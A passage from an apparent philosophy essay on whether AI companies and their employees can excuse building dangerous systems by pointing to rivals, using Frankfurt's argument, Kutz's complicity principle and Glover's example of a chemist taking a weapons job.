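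A developer has more than a flicker of freedom, because it can stop, even though it can't prevent the catastrophe. If a backup doesn't excuse Jones, who could not have avoided the act, it is hard to see why it should excuse a developer that could. This extends Frankfurt's argument, since he was discussing responsibility for acts and the developer is denying responsibility for an outcome.

Black gives Jones no excuse because he has no influence on Jones's decision. Suppose an engineer builds a dangerous system for the salary and the excitement, and mentions rival companies only when someone criticises her. She is like Jones, because her rivals play no part in why she acts. Another engineer would resign tomorrow if the rivals stopped, so they do play a part in his decision, and Frankfurt's example doesn't settle whether they excuse him. Similarly, George may take the job because the other chemist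 would do more damage. He is still responsible for taking it, but he can try to justify his choice, which is different from claiming he had no choice.

Frankfurt's argument is about blame, so it doesn't tell a company whether stopping would do any good.

### Complicity

Christopher Kutz bases accountability on what people intend to do together, without requiring that each person make a difference. His main example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945, which involved more than a thousand aircraft and started a firestorm that killed about 25,000 people. If one crew had stayed at home, the city would still have burned. In *Complicitous Accountability* (2010), Kutz argues that each airman is accountable for the firestorm because each intended to do his part in the joint raid.

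Under Kutz's complicity principle, people are accountable for the harm a group does when they intentionally take part, whatever difference they make individually. They must have what he calls a participatory intention, meaning they intend to contribute to a joint act. The principle applies to people the but-for test misses, including an employee a company could replace within a week.

Kutz's principle applies more easily to colleagues than to competitors. Engineers training the same model know that they are working on a joint project and mean to contribute to it, so on Kutz's view each is accountable for what the model does. Two rival developers have no joint project. If both release lethal systems on the same morning, Kutz's principle makes each company's staff accountable for their own company's release but not for the other's. We still need Parfit's principle about sets to say that the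 two companies did something wrong together.

People disagree about how much of a person's accountability their intention can explain. The legal philosopher John Gardner accepts that it would be best if nobody committed wrongs, then asks what follows if others will commit them whatever one does. In *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, Levine responds to Gardner's critical review of Kutz's book by saying that Kutz does recognise a special accountability for people who directly cause harm. On this reading, accountability for complicity is added to accountability for directly causing harm. It would be odd if complicity were the only basis for accountability, because then a pilot whose bombs all missed would be exactly as accountable as one whose bombs killed a family.

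People can also be accountable for something without having acted wrongly. Levine says that people involved in killing civilians in a war owe an account of what they did and ought to feel deep regret, even if the deaths were unavoidable. A safety researcher who joins an AI company to make its models less dangerous still intends to contribute to its work. If one of those models causes a catastrophe, the researcher would owe such an account, though it might be a good one. Glover's scientist who takes the job to work slowly is a harder case. He does as little as he can, so it is doubtful that he intends to contribute at all.

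### AI developers and their staff

Philosophers seem to have published very little that applies these arguments directly to companies building dangerous AI. The closest recent paper, *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025), is about companies that might commit a different wrong by mistreating whole brain emulations, which could be capable of suffering. One defence of mistreating an emulation is that it is a lesser evil. Another is based on competition between companies.

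The paper argues that the first defence deserves scepticism by default, because people have often justified atrocities against outsiders as serving their own group's interests. It calls the second "perversely self-fulfilling", because companies that all acted on it would create the very competition they cite as their reason, and could weaken that competition by all ignoring it. The paper does not rule out that aligning AI systems that deserve moral consideration could be justified.

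Carlsmith's point about self-fulfilling prophecies concerned what companies predict, while this one concerns what they can fairly offer as an excuse. A company that helped create the race has a weaker excuse than George, who had nothing to do with the laboratory's existence or the other chemist's enthusiasm. But this depends on the company's influence, and a small developer that joined late and has never affected its rivals' plans is closer to George.

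Individual employees have received more attention, mainly in essays and forum posts. Joe Carlsmith wrote *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) when he took a job helping to design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. He discusses the concern that a salary and shares in a company can distort an employee's judgement about it. Another concern is that when people who worry about safety join a company, outsiders may trust it more than they should. Both are side effects of the kind Glover described. Misplaced trust could make the outcome worse even if the employee's work is harmless and someone else would otherwise have done it.

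*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers whether the benefits could make up for such costs. It credits Anthropic and Google DeepMind with landmark research on alignment and on how models work internally, but does not conclude that this makes a job at such a company good on balance. It warns that engineers who join people with a certain outlook will probably adopt it too.

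That warning matters most to people who take part in order to reduce harm. Someone who joins an AI company to make its systems safer is relying on a prediction about what they will achieve and what their replacement would have done, while someone who works there purely for the money doesn't need one. The person who joined for safety has to keep checking that prediction while the company pays them and most of their colleagues share it. George could deal with this by deciding, before he started, what he would refuse to work on and how much the research would have to speed up before he left.
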